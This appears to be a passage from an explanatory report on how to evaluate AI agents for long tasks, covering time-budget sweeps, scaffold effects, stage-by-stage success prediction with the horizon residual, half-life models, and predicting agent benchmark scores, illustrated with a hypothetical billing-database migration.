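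Some limit is still useful, because a few hopeless runs can use most of the compute. Zhou and colleagues ran Gemma in the scaffold OpenClaw on 587 difficult academic questions. The 10% of attempts with the most output produced 62.2% of all output tokens and no correct answers. A cap that stopped only those attempts would not have lowered accuracy on these questions, but Zhou and colleagues point out that these totals can't be used to tell how early a failure becomes predictable.

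### Sweeping the budget

Instead of defending a single limit, the company can test several and see whether its conclusion depends on the choice. A budget sweep goes like this:

1. Choose four or five limits, each double the one before, since extra time usually helps less and less.
2. Keep the scaffold, instructions and tests the same at every limit.
3. Run each agent several times on every test at every limit, starting afresh each time.
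4. Plot each agent's success rate against the limit, with error bars, and note how many runs hit the limit.
5. Look for levelling off, where doubling the limit adds no more than noise and few runs run out of time.
6. Look for crossings, where one agent's curve passes another's.
7. Report the range of limits in which the order is stable and the range in which it is unclear.

Suppose that the company runs two agents ten times on each of its twenty tests and gets these success rates:

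| Limit in minutes | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 50% | 55% | 57% | 58% |
| Agent B | 25% | 38% | 52% | 63% | 69% |

Each figure comes from 200 runs, so the standard error of the difference between the agents is about five percentage points if the runs are independent. A is ahead at 15 and 30 minutes and B is ahead at 240, while the differences at 60 and 120 minutes are too small to interpret. A company that tested only at one hour would have concluded that the agents were about equal. The sweep shows that A has stopped improving and B may still be gaining, which favours B for a long project. But even the longest limit is a tiny part of four weeks, and performance that levels off on one-hour tasks does not establish a ceiling for longer ones.

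A full sweep at these limits could need up to 1,550 hours of running time per agent. A faster method is to run the agents once with a generous limit, record when each one finishes, and then rescore the results as if the limit had been shorter. Zhou and colleagues rescored their results at 17 time caps and found that the rankings were stable once the caps were long enough. However, rescoring doesn't show how agents would behave under shorter limits. An agent with four hours may spend the first hour exploring, and would have worked differently if it had only one hour.

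### What published sweeps have found

*RE-Bench*, a well-known 2024 study by Wijk and colleagues, compared AI agents with 61 human experts on the same seven problems in machine-learning research. The study came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents made quick early gains and then improved slowly. A prediction based on the two-hour scores would therefore have been wrong about who would do better with a full working day. The agents used models from that year, so the result doesn't show how today's agents compare with experts.

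*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten openly available models on four data-science competitions with time limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, and took the median of five successful runs at each limit. In 23 of the 40 model-competition pairs, the median never got worse as the limit rose. If time made no difference and the three medians fell in random order, this would happen in about seven pairs, so extra time did help. In the other 17 pairs, the median got worse at least once, and Pinchuk warns that five runs are few for judging an individual model.

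The order at the top was stable in some competitions. In a forecast of shop visits, the model MiniMax-M2.1 had the smallest error at all three limits. In a competition to predict which bank customers would leave, MiniMax-M2.1 led at 240 seconds with 0.9267, and gpt-oss-120b led at 1,200 seconds with 0.9280. The best models' scores were so close that this change of leader could easily be noise.

TML-bench also shows two problems to avoid in a sweep. Its instructions changed with the time limit, and at 1,200 seconds they steered the agent towards a particular machine-learning method, so the effect of the extra time can't be separated from the effect of the instructions. Pinchuk's combined scores are also hard to compare across limits. At each limit the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so the average can rise because the other models have moved closer to the leader, even if none has improved.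 A sweep should plot scores on a scale that stays the same at every limit.

Ding and colleagues ran several models at the standard time limits, at half those limits and at double. Halving the time lowered every model's score sharply, while doubling it brought smaller gains. GPT-5.4 rose from 50.3% to 56.5% with double time. Its score had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points across three runs at the standard limit, so the gain is probably real. This means the model's score had not levelled off at the standard limit, and the published score partly measures speed.

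### Two reversals

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) compares two ways for an agent to spend 12 hours on a game. In sequential refinement, the scaffold stays fixed and the agent keeps revising its solution in response to its scores. In harness scaling, the model also revises its own scaffold, for example by recording lessons from failed attempts. It considers revising the scaffold after every three submissions or every two hours, whichever comes first.

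On a dungeon-exploration game, GPT-5.4 scored 9.3 after two hours with sequential refinement, which uses a fixed scaffold, and 8.3 with a scaffold that changed during the run. By twelve hours, the fixed scaffold had gained 0.6 points, reaching 9.9, and the changing one had gained 5.0, reaching 13.3. If both had improved at a steady rate between those two points, the changing scaffold would have taken the lead after about four and a quarter hours. A likely explanation is that revising the scaffold takes time that could have gone into playing, and a lesson from the first hour can help only in later attempts.

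The scores are averages of two runs, so the one-point lead at two hours is weak evidence. After twelve hours, GPT-5.4 still did slightly better with the fixed scaffold than with harness scaling on two of the five games. For the billing company, the dungeon game suggests that an agent that spends time taking notes or building tools may look slow in a one-hour test and still be the better choice for four weeks.

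In the other reversal, the effect of extra time depended on how much the agent was told. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents scientific tasks that required them to find and run a specialised model, with time limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes. Besides the time limit, they varied how much they told the agents, the size of the language model, and the instructions for reasoning and checking. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times per task.

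One task was to estimate the redshift of galaxies, a measure of how far their light has been stretched, from images. On this task, agents given only the task description scored lower when they had more time. Across the three tasks where the specialised model beat the language model alone, agents that knew which model to use and how to load and call it did better with more time. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that an agent without the right information mainly uses extra time to continue with an approach that doesn't work.

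A fall like this can come partly from the scoring, because the averages include only runs in which the agent submitted an answer. For example, four of ten runs might finish within five minutes, with an average score of 0.8. If a twenty-minute limit lets another four finish with an average of 0.4, the overall average falls to 0.6 even though no run got worse. Wiedmann and colleagues found that their patterns largely held among configurations that finished under every limit, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

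The time limit mattered much less than the information. Going from the worst to the best time limit changed the average score by 0.14 to 0.26 of the standard deviation between repeated runs, depending on the task, compared with 1.45 to 1.93 for information. But those results come from three sizes of the same open model, Qwen3.5. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect of the five factors. The company therefore can't rely on a study of other agents to choose its time limit. It also has to decide what the agent may know. If the real agent will have the old database's manual, the tests should include it.

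### The scaffold as a test condition

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model works from. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, but 99.9% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools. Both scores are correct, so a claim based on either has to name the scaffold.

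The size of this effect varies by model. Wang and colleagues also ran ARC-AGI-3 with a limit of 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.3 in Claude Code, its maker's general coding scaffold, and 43.3 in a scaffold with tools for inspecting images. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 4.6 in Codex, its maker's coding scaffold, and 21.1 in the one with image tools, so no fixed correction could convert scores from one scaffold to the other.

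A scaffold does not always help. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, all three scaffolds lowered Qwen's scores on all five sets of questions, compared with the model answering alone, but ZeroClaw raised Gemma's scores on all five.

The time limit causes some of the apparent differences between scaffolds. Ding and colleagues ran the model MiMo V2 Pro in four scaffolds, and its score ranged from 29.9% in Claude Code to 48.1% in Hermes Agent. Claude Code was the slowest scaffold for three of the four models they tested, and its runs more often ran out of time before producing anything to grade. The gap might shrink with a longer time limit. A company should compare scaffolds at two or more time limits, and treat the stability of rankings across scaffolds as a separate question.

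The number of attempts and the feedback the agent receives also affect its score. Wang and colleagues tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With one attempt per task, the models solved 67.6% on average. With five attempts, and the benchmark's own tests to pick out a successful one, they solved 82.0%. When the models had to choose among their five attempts without those tests, they averaged 72.3%, compared with 68.2% for single attempts in that experiment. The billing company will have no such tests for its migration, so a score that relied on them would be too optimistic.

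### Typical and maximum performance

Even with a suitable limit and scaffold, a short test may measure an agent's best performance rather than its typical performance. *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, 1988) compared the two in supermarket cashiers. Checkout scanners recorded the cashiers' speed on ordinary days, and the researchers also asked them to process a standard trolley of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. The two measures of speed correlated at only 0.14 for new cashiers and 0.32 for experienced ones, so the fastest cashiers in the trial were often not the fastest in everyday work.

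Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli called the trial a measure of maximum performance. People give a maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to keep up the effort. Their typical performance is what they do over weeks without special attention, and it depends more on motivation.

The main cause of the gap between the two kinds of performance is absent in AI agents, even though a one-hour agent test resembles the trolley trial. The software doesn't get tired or bored, and each new session starts from the same state as the last one did. There is therefore no reason to expect its effort to decline in the fourth week, and the cashiers' correlations can't be used to estimate how an agent's performance over a short period relates to its performance over a long one.

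Agents vary from run to run, though, so their best and typical results can differ a great deal. Wiedmann and colleagues found that, among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. Zhou and colleagues gave the model Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode 30 AIME problems, four times each. With its usual tools, it solved every problem at least once, but only 104 of its 120 attempts were correct. Removing the tool descriptions improved its typical performance, with 116 correct attempts, but it never solved one of the problems. A company that will run its migration only once should care more about the typical result.

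Long work also changes an agent in a way that has no close parallel among the cashiers. Over four weeks, its record of the work grows too long for the model to process at once, so the scaffold has to shorten it or leave parts out. The agent may then work differently in its hundredth hour than in its first, even if its earlier mistakes have not damaged the database.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a small scale by letting Qwen keep a memory of earlier attempts at AIME problems. The memory raised its scores in OpenCode and lowered them in OpenClaw and ZeroClaw. These were short mathematics problems, so the result is little help in estimating the size of the effect over weeks, but it does mean that the company can't take for granted whether memory will help or hurt.

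The company can measure some of this within its one-hour tests by giving the agent the same test, with the same time limit, in a fresh session and near the end of a long session full of migration work. If the agent does much worse in the long session, its scores from fresh sessions overestimate how well it will do in the later stages of the migration.

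## Predicting the long task from its separate stages

Once the company has a success rate for each stage of the billing migration, it still needs to estimate how often an agent would complete all ten. The simplest estimate is the product of the ten rates. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose using this product to predict success on the whole task, then running the whole task and measuring how far the result differs from the prediction. They know of no study that has carried out every part of this proposal.

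### From stages to a prediction

The method starts by dividing the task into stages, each with an acceptance condition that a tester can check, such as "every customer's balance in the copy matches the original". A fixed number of steps can't mark the end of a stage, because an agent can take many steps without completing anything.

The tester then prepares a checkpoint, or saved starting point, for each stage. Peng and colleagues ask testers to declare the state of the environment, the history the agent can see, the information it receives, and its budget. For stage 5 of the migration, these might be a correctly converted copy of the database, notes from the first four stages, an instruction to reconcile the copy, and a two-hour limit. The model, tools, memory and scaffold have to be the same as in the full run.

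Repeated runs from the checkpoint give an estimate of *q*ᵢ, the probability that the agent passes stage *i* when all the earlier stages are complete. The prediction for the whole task is the product of these probabilities:

P_expected = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

An agent that passes the first of two stages 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time should complete both 72% of the time. This multiplication follows from the chain rule of probability, but a *q*ᵢ measured from a checkpoint may differ from the agent's success rate at that point in a real run. The prediction therefore depends on three assumptions.

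*One fixed path.* Every attempt goes through the same stages, and success requires all of them.

*Compatible checkpoints.* Each checkpoint resembles the state the agent would have reached by itself. Suppose the agent stores discounts in a separate table in stage 2, which is a good design. If the stage 3 test starts from a reference design that keeps discounts in the invoice table, it measures success at a job the agent would not have faced.

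*No recovery.* A failed stage ends the attempt, so the agent never returns to repair it.

When attempts can branch or recover, Peng and colleagues recommend simulating how the agent moves from one state to another instead of multiplying the stage success rates. They also warn against multiplying stage success rates that have been averaged across different tasks. If an agent always passes both stages of an easy migration and passes each stage of a hard one half the time, it should complete the easy one 100% of the time and the hard one 25% of the time, for an average of 62.5%. Averaging each stage across the two migrations and then multiplying gives 75% × 75%, or about 56%.

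### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues compare the prediction with P_observed, the success rate in full runs, by taking the natural logarithm of their ratio. They call the result the horizon residual:

Γ = log(P_expected / P_observed)

The paper's example is a coding agent that has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. The predicted success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the agent completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is log(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, so the prediction was about four times the actual rate. A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a negative one means the agent did better than predicted.

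All these rates are estimates, so the residual has a margin of error. If stage *i* gets *m*ᵢ runs, the whole task gets *m*₀ runs, and all the runs are independent, the variance is approximately

Var(Γ) ≈ Σ (1 − *q*ᵢ)/(*m*ᵢ*q*ᵢ) + (1 − P_observed)/(*m*₀P_observed)

With 50 runs of each repair and 50 full runs, the four repairs contribute 0.02 to the residual's variance and the full runs contribute 0.18. The standard error is about 0.45, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 2.3, which means the prediction could be too high by a factor of 1.7 to 10. Since nine-tenths of the variance comes from the full runs, more tests of single repairs would hardly narrow the interval. With only 20 full runs, there would be a 12% chance that none succeeded, in which case the residual could not be calculated.

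Runs that share tasks or saved states are not independent, and Peng and colleagues say that the formula then understates the variance, which makes the interval too narrow. Correlation among the stage runs is a more likely cause than the one they give, which is that stage results and full-run results on the same task tend to rise and fall together. That would make the difference between the two more stable, so the formula would overstate the variance. Their remedy accounts for both correlations. It repeatedly draws random samples of whole tasks, each with all its runs, and measures how much the residual varies across the samples.

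If testers can check each stage during the full runs, they can also find where the shortfall appears. Let *r*ᵢ be the success rate at stage *i* among full runs that have passed every earlier stage. The residual is then the sum of log(*q*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ) over the stages. In Peng and colleagues' example, the four repairs might contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so testers would look at the third repair first. The original mistake may have happened at an earlier stage, though. A wrong currency field from stage 3 of the migration might cause no failure until the first invoices go out in stage 10. The estimates for later stages also come from very few runs. With these figures, only about seven of 50 full runs would complete the first three repairs.

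### Why success falls with length

An agent is more likely to fail a task with more stages, even if all stages are equally hard, because it has more chances to make an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that succeeds at each step with the same probability *p* and never recovers from an error. It completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ, so its success rate falls to *s* after about log(*s*)/log(*p*) steps. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.5%, 138 steps. The gain of half a percentage point might look like noise on a short test, but it doubles the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate.

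A long task may also contain harder stages than a short one, such as the switch-over in the billing migration. A stage may become harder because of what the agent has already done, for instance if it has damaged the database or has to search a very long record for an old decision. Peng and colleagues call this trajectory-induced degradation.

The product baseline accounts for the first two causes because it multiplies the agent's measured success rates on every stage. The residual includes the effects of the agent's earlier work, recovery, and any mismatch between the checkpoints and the full run.

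Counting steps or hours does not separate these causes. A hundred independent renames are a lot of work, but a mistake in one need not affect the next. Changing a database schema, then the storage code, then the interface and then the programs that use it takes only four stages, but each depends on the one before. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest reporting both the number of stages and the length of the longest chain of dependent stages, and comparing tasks that differ in only one of the two.

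In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) systematically lengthened tasks by inserting extra necessary steps into operating-system and database tasks and by joining separate web and robotics tasks. The success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few additions on web tasks, and after more on operating-system and database tasks.

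If an agent has the same success rate at every stage, its overall success drops most at the start. At 90% per stage, overall success is 90% after one stage, 81% after two and 73% after three. A slow decline followed by a sharp one therefore suggests that the added stages were harder or that earlier work interfered with them, but the curves don't show which.

### How recovery can reverse a ranking

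If agent A passes each of the ten billing stages 95% of the time and agent B 90%, multiplying the stage pass rates gives a prediction that A will complete 60% of migrations and B 35%.

The stage tests ended when the agent handed in its work, so they don't show what it does when it discovers a mistake later. In the real migration, reconciling the databases in stage 5 might expose a bad conversion from stage 3, and the agent could go back and fix it. If an agent repairs a share *ρ* of its failed stages, its effective success rate per stage is *q* + (1 − *q*)*ρ*.

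| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per stage | 95% | 90% |
| Whole migration, no recovery | 60% | 35% |
| Share of errors repaired | 50% | 80% |
| Whole migration, with recovery | 78% | 82% |
| The same, if switch-over errors are permanent | 76% | 75% |

B makes twice as many errors as A but overtakes it because it leaves fewer of them unrepaired. Since A repairs half of its errors, B must repair more than 75% of its own to come out ahead. This advantage is fragile, as the last row shows. If a failed switch-over sends out wrong invoices that nobody can take back, repair is impossible at that stage and the two agents are practically equal.

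To estimate the share of errors that each agent repairs, the company can have the agent continue from its own flawed test output and count how often it fixes the fault. The company can then simulate the migration using that rate, the stage success rates and the time that repairs take.

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues ran agents ten times from a prepared starting point at each milestone, according to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026). The paper also cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates based on milestones can understate success on the whole task. Recovery that the milestone tests didn't measure would have this effect, so it may matter in practice, but other explanations are possible.

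### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a continuous version of the product, which needs no list of stages. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he compares an agent's success to radioactive decay. A task contains a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and a longer task contains more of them. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need, the probability of completing the task is

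S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *t* is the human working time and *h* is the agent's half-life. The half-life is the same as the 50% time horizon, which METR estimates by fitting success rates against human task length. The model also predicts that the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life.

If an engineer's four weeks amount to 160 working hours, the migration is four half-lives long for an agent with a half-life of 40 hours. The agent would have a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of completing it.

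Like the product, this model assumes that failures are final. It also assumes that risk is spread evenly over human working time, so an hour spent listing old programs carries the same risk as an hour spent switching over. The stage method allows for a short, risky stage because each *q*ᵢ can be different.

Later analyses cast doubt on the constant risk. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord himself now thinks the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. It also cites estimates by Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which

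S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

Here *s* sets the time scale, and the risk is constant if κ equals 1 and declines if κ is smaller. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With the same 40-hour half-life, a κ between 0.6 and 0.9 would raise the predicted success rate on the migration from 6% to between 9% and 20%.

The risk can seem to decline even if it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It completes 72% of ten-hour tasks and 25% of hundred-hour tasks, because nearly all its successes at a hundred hours are on the easier kind. A single constant risk fitted to the ten-hour result would predict less than 4% at a hundred hours.

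*Within-task hazards* makes this objection to curves fitted across many tasks, and Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote. Such curves can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, recovers from its errors, or merely does better on some kinds of tasks. Running the same task repeatedly and recording when each failure occurs is a better way to find out. For the migration, a stage-by-stage estimate is also easier to check than a half-life estimated from a mix of other tasks.

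### Working on one's own earlier output

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents do worse when they build on their own work. It used 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. In one condition, an agent started each bug from code with the official fixes for all earlier bugs. In another, it continued from its own earlier changes, with a fresh conversation for each bug. Across seven models and three ways of managing the conversation, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from corrected code and 36.5% when they started from their own.

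When GPT-5.5 started from corrected code, it fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves. When it continued from its own code, it fixed 63%, 41% and 28%. Some of the later failures came from earlier fixes that were too narrow. In one chain, the official fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. A later test then failed, even though the agent had correctly changed the file that the later bug concerned.

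These per-bug averages exaggerate the effect on completing a whole chain. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from corrected code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own work. Each corrected-code attempt was a separate run, so the 20.0% is in effect the product baseline, calculated for each chain and then averaged. The residual is log(20.0/17.0), or 0.16.

The two comparisons differ because the agents in ChainSWE kept going after a failure. The 36.5% includes many bugs that an agent attempted after failing an earlier one, when it could no longer complete the chain. The whole-task baseline covers only attempts in which every earlier stage has succeeded. Much of the harm that Jin and colleagues measured seems to have occurred in chains that had already failed. This harm would still matter to a company that wants as many bugs fixed as possible, or that expects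 the agent to recover.

Even a residual of 0.16 could matter over ten stages. In a three-bug chain, two of the bugs depend on inherited work, so each of those two accounts for about 0.08. If each of the nine inherited stages in the billing migration had the same effect, the product would be too high by a factor of two, and agent A's 60% would fall to about 29%. This estimate is rough because success on whole chains fell in only 17 of the 21 combinations of model and conversation setting, rising in two and staying the same in two, and because nobody knows whether the effect per stage is constant over longer chains.

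Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, found a larger gap over longer sequences. They reconstructed 98 milestones from the histories of seven software projects. Agents worked on the milestones either separately, starting each from the official code, or continuously, building on their own earlier code. Scores were above 80% on separate milestones, but the best continuous score was 38.03%. On the project scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% separately and 21.1% continuously. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

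Each of these scores combines the share of required new tests that the agent gets to pass with a measure of how much it breaks. The scores are therefore not success probabilities, and multiplying them would be meaningless. An average milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 existing ones that should still pass. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 old ones, just 0.3% of them, scores about 68% without completing the milestone. The best rate of fully completed milestones in the continuous condition was 13.37%.

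Compounding alone doesn't explain the fall in scores, though, because it reduces the chance of completing all the milestones but not the average result per milestone. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate while the number of old features they had broken grew. The billing company therefore has reason to rerun the checks from earlier stages after each new stage.

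### Partial progress and shared time

Testers often give partial credit on long tasks, but a high average score does not necessarily mean a high chance of finishing the task. An agent that completes nine of ten stages in every run averages 90% and never finishes. An agent that completes all ten stages in nine runs out of ten, and none in the remaining run, has the same average but finishes 90% of the time.

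Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, show how large this difference can be. They split 46 command-line tasks into graded parts and gave 17 models up to about 90 minutes per task. Only 50 of the 782 runs (6.4%) passed, meaning they earned at least 95% of the available credit, while 62.8% made partial progress. Ninety runs earned at least 75% of the credit but did not pass. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks, though one of its runs earned 94%.

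Of the 660 failed runs that Li and colleagues sorted by how they ended, 518 ran out of time while the agent was still working. This creates a problem for the product baseline. If each stage test has its own two-hour limit but the full run has less time than all the stage tests combined, the agent can run out of time even if its earlier work causes no trouble. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting the time, tokens and retries for both the stage tests and the full runs, and repeating the comparison with equal total budgets where possible.

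In 14 other runs, the agent stopped on its own with at least 75% of the credit. Li and colleagues attribute this to poor checking by the agents. But seven models stopped at a similar score on the same task, so the instructions may not have made the remaining requirements clear. Scores taken only at the end also don't show when the trouble started. Repeated checks during a run, which *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) discusses, can show whether an agent keeps making progress, stalls, or loses what it had achieved.

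### Finding the cause of a residual

A positive residual means that full runs go worse than the stage tests predict, which could have several causes. In the four-repair example, the agent may have damaged the code, lost track of the goal in a long conversation, or skipped its checks. The stage tests may also be too easy, because starting from a checkpoint reveals the next step, which the agent may have to work out for itself in the full task.

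The residual can also be zero when the stages affect one another, if those effects cancel out. Suppose that working on its own output doubles agent A's error rate from 5% to 10% per stage, but the agent repairs half of its errors. Its final error rate is still 5% per stage, so it completes 60% of migrations and has a residual of zero.

To find a cause, testers have to change one condition and repeat the full runs. For the billing migration, they might try these changes:

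| Suspected cause | Change in the full run | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Long or cluttered conversation | Start a new conversation at each stage | Database, notes, instructions and budget |
| Damage from earlier stages | Replace the agent's output with a corrected version after each stage | Conversation, instructions and budget |
| Mistakes the agent overlooks | Run an independent check after each stage and show the agent the result | Starting database and total budget |
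| Trouble working out what comes next | State the goal of each stage | Database, conversation and budget |

Sinha and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

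Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, models with an error-free history were less accurate than on the first turn, so a long history alone did some harm. With histories of the same length, models did worse as the share of errors rose, so the extra decline must have come from the errors. Larger models were no less affected by these errors, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected. Most current agents reason before answering, so their failures on long tasks may have other causes.

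ChainSWE made a similar comparison, with a third condition in which agents continued from their own code and also kept the conversation from earlier bugs. They fixed 36.9% of bugs, nearly the same as the 36.5% with a fresh conversation. Only GPT-5.5 clearly benefited, improving from 42.2% to 46.8%. For most of these agents, then, the state of the code mattered far more than whether they kept the earlier conversation.

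Reading the records of failed runs gives weaker evidence. Wang, Bai and colleagues had a language model sort failures into seven categories, including planning errors and forgotten instructions. Its labels agreed well with one human's on 40 runs. But several labels can apply to the same run, and agreement on what went wrong doesn't show that the agent would have succeeded without that error.

Peng and colleagues cite a study of project-sized software tasks in which the success rate was 0 out of 71 for runs where the conversation was shortened partway through and 8.9% for the others. Shortening may have removed important information, or runs that were already going badly may have grown long enough to need it. To tell these explanations apart, testers would have to choose at random which conversations to shorten.

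Comparing residuals requires a separate prediction for each changed condition. Suppose an independent check raises success in full runs from 10% to 20%, and also raises success on each of the four repairs from 80% to 95%. The prediction then rises from 41% to 81%, and the residual stays at about 1.4. The check has doubled the success rate, which may be all the company cares about, but the gap between the stage tests and the full run is about the same.

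The residual also depends on how the testers divide the task. Peng and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with several reasonable sets of stages and checkpoints, chosen in advance, and reporting the range. If the residual for the migration is positive with ten stages but negative with six, the company can't yet say whether the agent does better or worse on the whole job than on its parts.

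## Checking short tests against long tasks that can be run

The billing company can't run its four-week migration often enough to check a forecast, but it can collect criterion evidence by comparing results on its one-hour tests with results on two-day migrations of small databases. If the tests don't predict how the two-day migrations go, the company has little reason to trust them on a longer job.

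### Running a criterion study

A study of this kind goes as follows:

1. Choose the longest task that each agent can attempt several times and that reviewers can score reliably.
2. Give the same agents, in the same scaffolds, both the short tests and the long task.
3. Before looking at the long-task results, fix the rule that turns test scores into a prediction. With enough freedom, someone can always find a weighting that fits afterwards.
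4. Set some agents aside, fit the rule to the others, and predict the results of those set aside.
5. Report the average size of the error as well as the correlation, and compare it with the error from guessing the average result for every agent.

The company needs the forecast error because a correlation reflects only the differences between agents, so it can be 1.0 even if every forecast is 40 points too high.

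The number of runs per agent limits how strongly predictions can correlate with observed success rates. Suppose the agents' true success rates on two-day migrations average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. With five runs per agent, luck adds about as much variation as the real differences do, so even a perfect predictor would correlate with the observed rates at only about 0.70. With twenty runs, the correlation would reach about 0.89. But twenty runs for each of twelve agents would take 480 agent-days, so a shorter task that the company can repeat may be a better test of the predictions than a longer one that it can run only twice.

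Reviewers also have to agree on what a good result is. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared financial models that different professional analysts built to value the same company. When they graded one analyst's model against another's, the median score was 0.33, meaning that only a third of the figures fell within the usual tolerances. The billing company would likewise count reasonable differences as errors if it graded each agent's new tables by their similarity to one engineer's design. Lu and colleagues therefore check arithmetic and structure exactly, but accept a range of professional values where the work requires judgment.

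### How PACE predicts agent scores

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 language models' answers to cheap, single-reply questions can predict their scores on four agent benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real bugs in software projects, and SWE-bench Multimodal adds screenshots and other images. In SWT-Bench, agents write tests that expose a bug. All 14 models ran in the same scaffold.

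PACE draws on nearly 60,000 candidate questions from 19 benchmarks of skills such as planning, coding and following instructions. For each agent benchmark, it uses two rules to select 100 of these questions.

Under the *local* rule, PACE calculates ρᵢ, the rank correlation between the models' scores on question *i* and their scores on the target benchmark. It then selects the questions with the largest absolute values of ρᵢ. Because the sign doesn't matter, these can include questions that stronger agents tend to get wrong.

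The *global* rule also favours questions that reflect the main differences between the models. To find these differences, PACE applies singular value decomposition, which summarises a large table of scores by a few underlying patterns. A question's leverage, *h*ᵢ, is the sum of its squared weights in these patterns. PACE selects the questions with the largest *h*ᵢ × |ρᵢ|.

Next, PACE condenses a model's scores on each group of questions into a few coordinates and fits a linear regression from these to the target score, choosing the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two groups' predictions:

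ŷ = λŷ_local + (1 − λ)ŷ_global

A target benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so a model's score depends partly on which tasks it includes. To allow for this, Song and colleagues redraw the target tasks at random many times and fit the regression to all the resulting scores together. They also use logistic regression to estimate the probability that one model is better than another from the differences between their question scores.

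They repeat the selection and the fitting 14 times, each time leaving out a different model and predicting its score. The results for the models left out were:

| Target benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
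| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

The method is cheap to apply to a new model. At the paper's estimated prices, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 430 SWT-Bench tasks would cost about $420, compared with about a dollar for the 100 questions. Reaching the same accuracy with a random selection of the target's own tasks cost roughly 100 times as much as PACE. However, someone must first pay for full agent runs of the models used to fit the regression.

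### Reading PACE's results

Song and colleagues report that, on average, their forecasts had an error under 4 points, had a rank correlation above 0.80 and put about 85% of pairs in the right order. But the benchmark with the smallest error, SWE-bench Verified, also had the worst ranking. This is probably because the models' scores on it are close together, so a forecast near the average has a small error even if it ranks the models wrongly. The lasso, a standard regression method that Song and colleagues used for comparison, had an average error of only 2.82 points on this benchmark, but its rank correlation was 0.15, so its forecasts were almost useless for choosing between models.

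The lasso's results also show why a study has to hold out agents. On the 14 models used to fit it, its error on SWE-bench Verified was zero to two decimal places and its ranking was perfect. With so many questions and so few models, some combination of questions will always fit. Even if all 60,000 questions were unrelated to the target and to one another, the best 100 would by chance have rank correlations of roughly 0.75 or more over 13 models. PACE's performance dropped less on new models, with its average rank correlation falling from 0.91 to 0.81.

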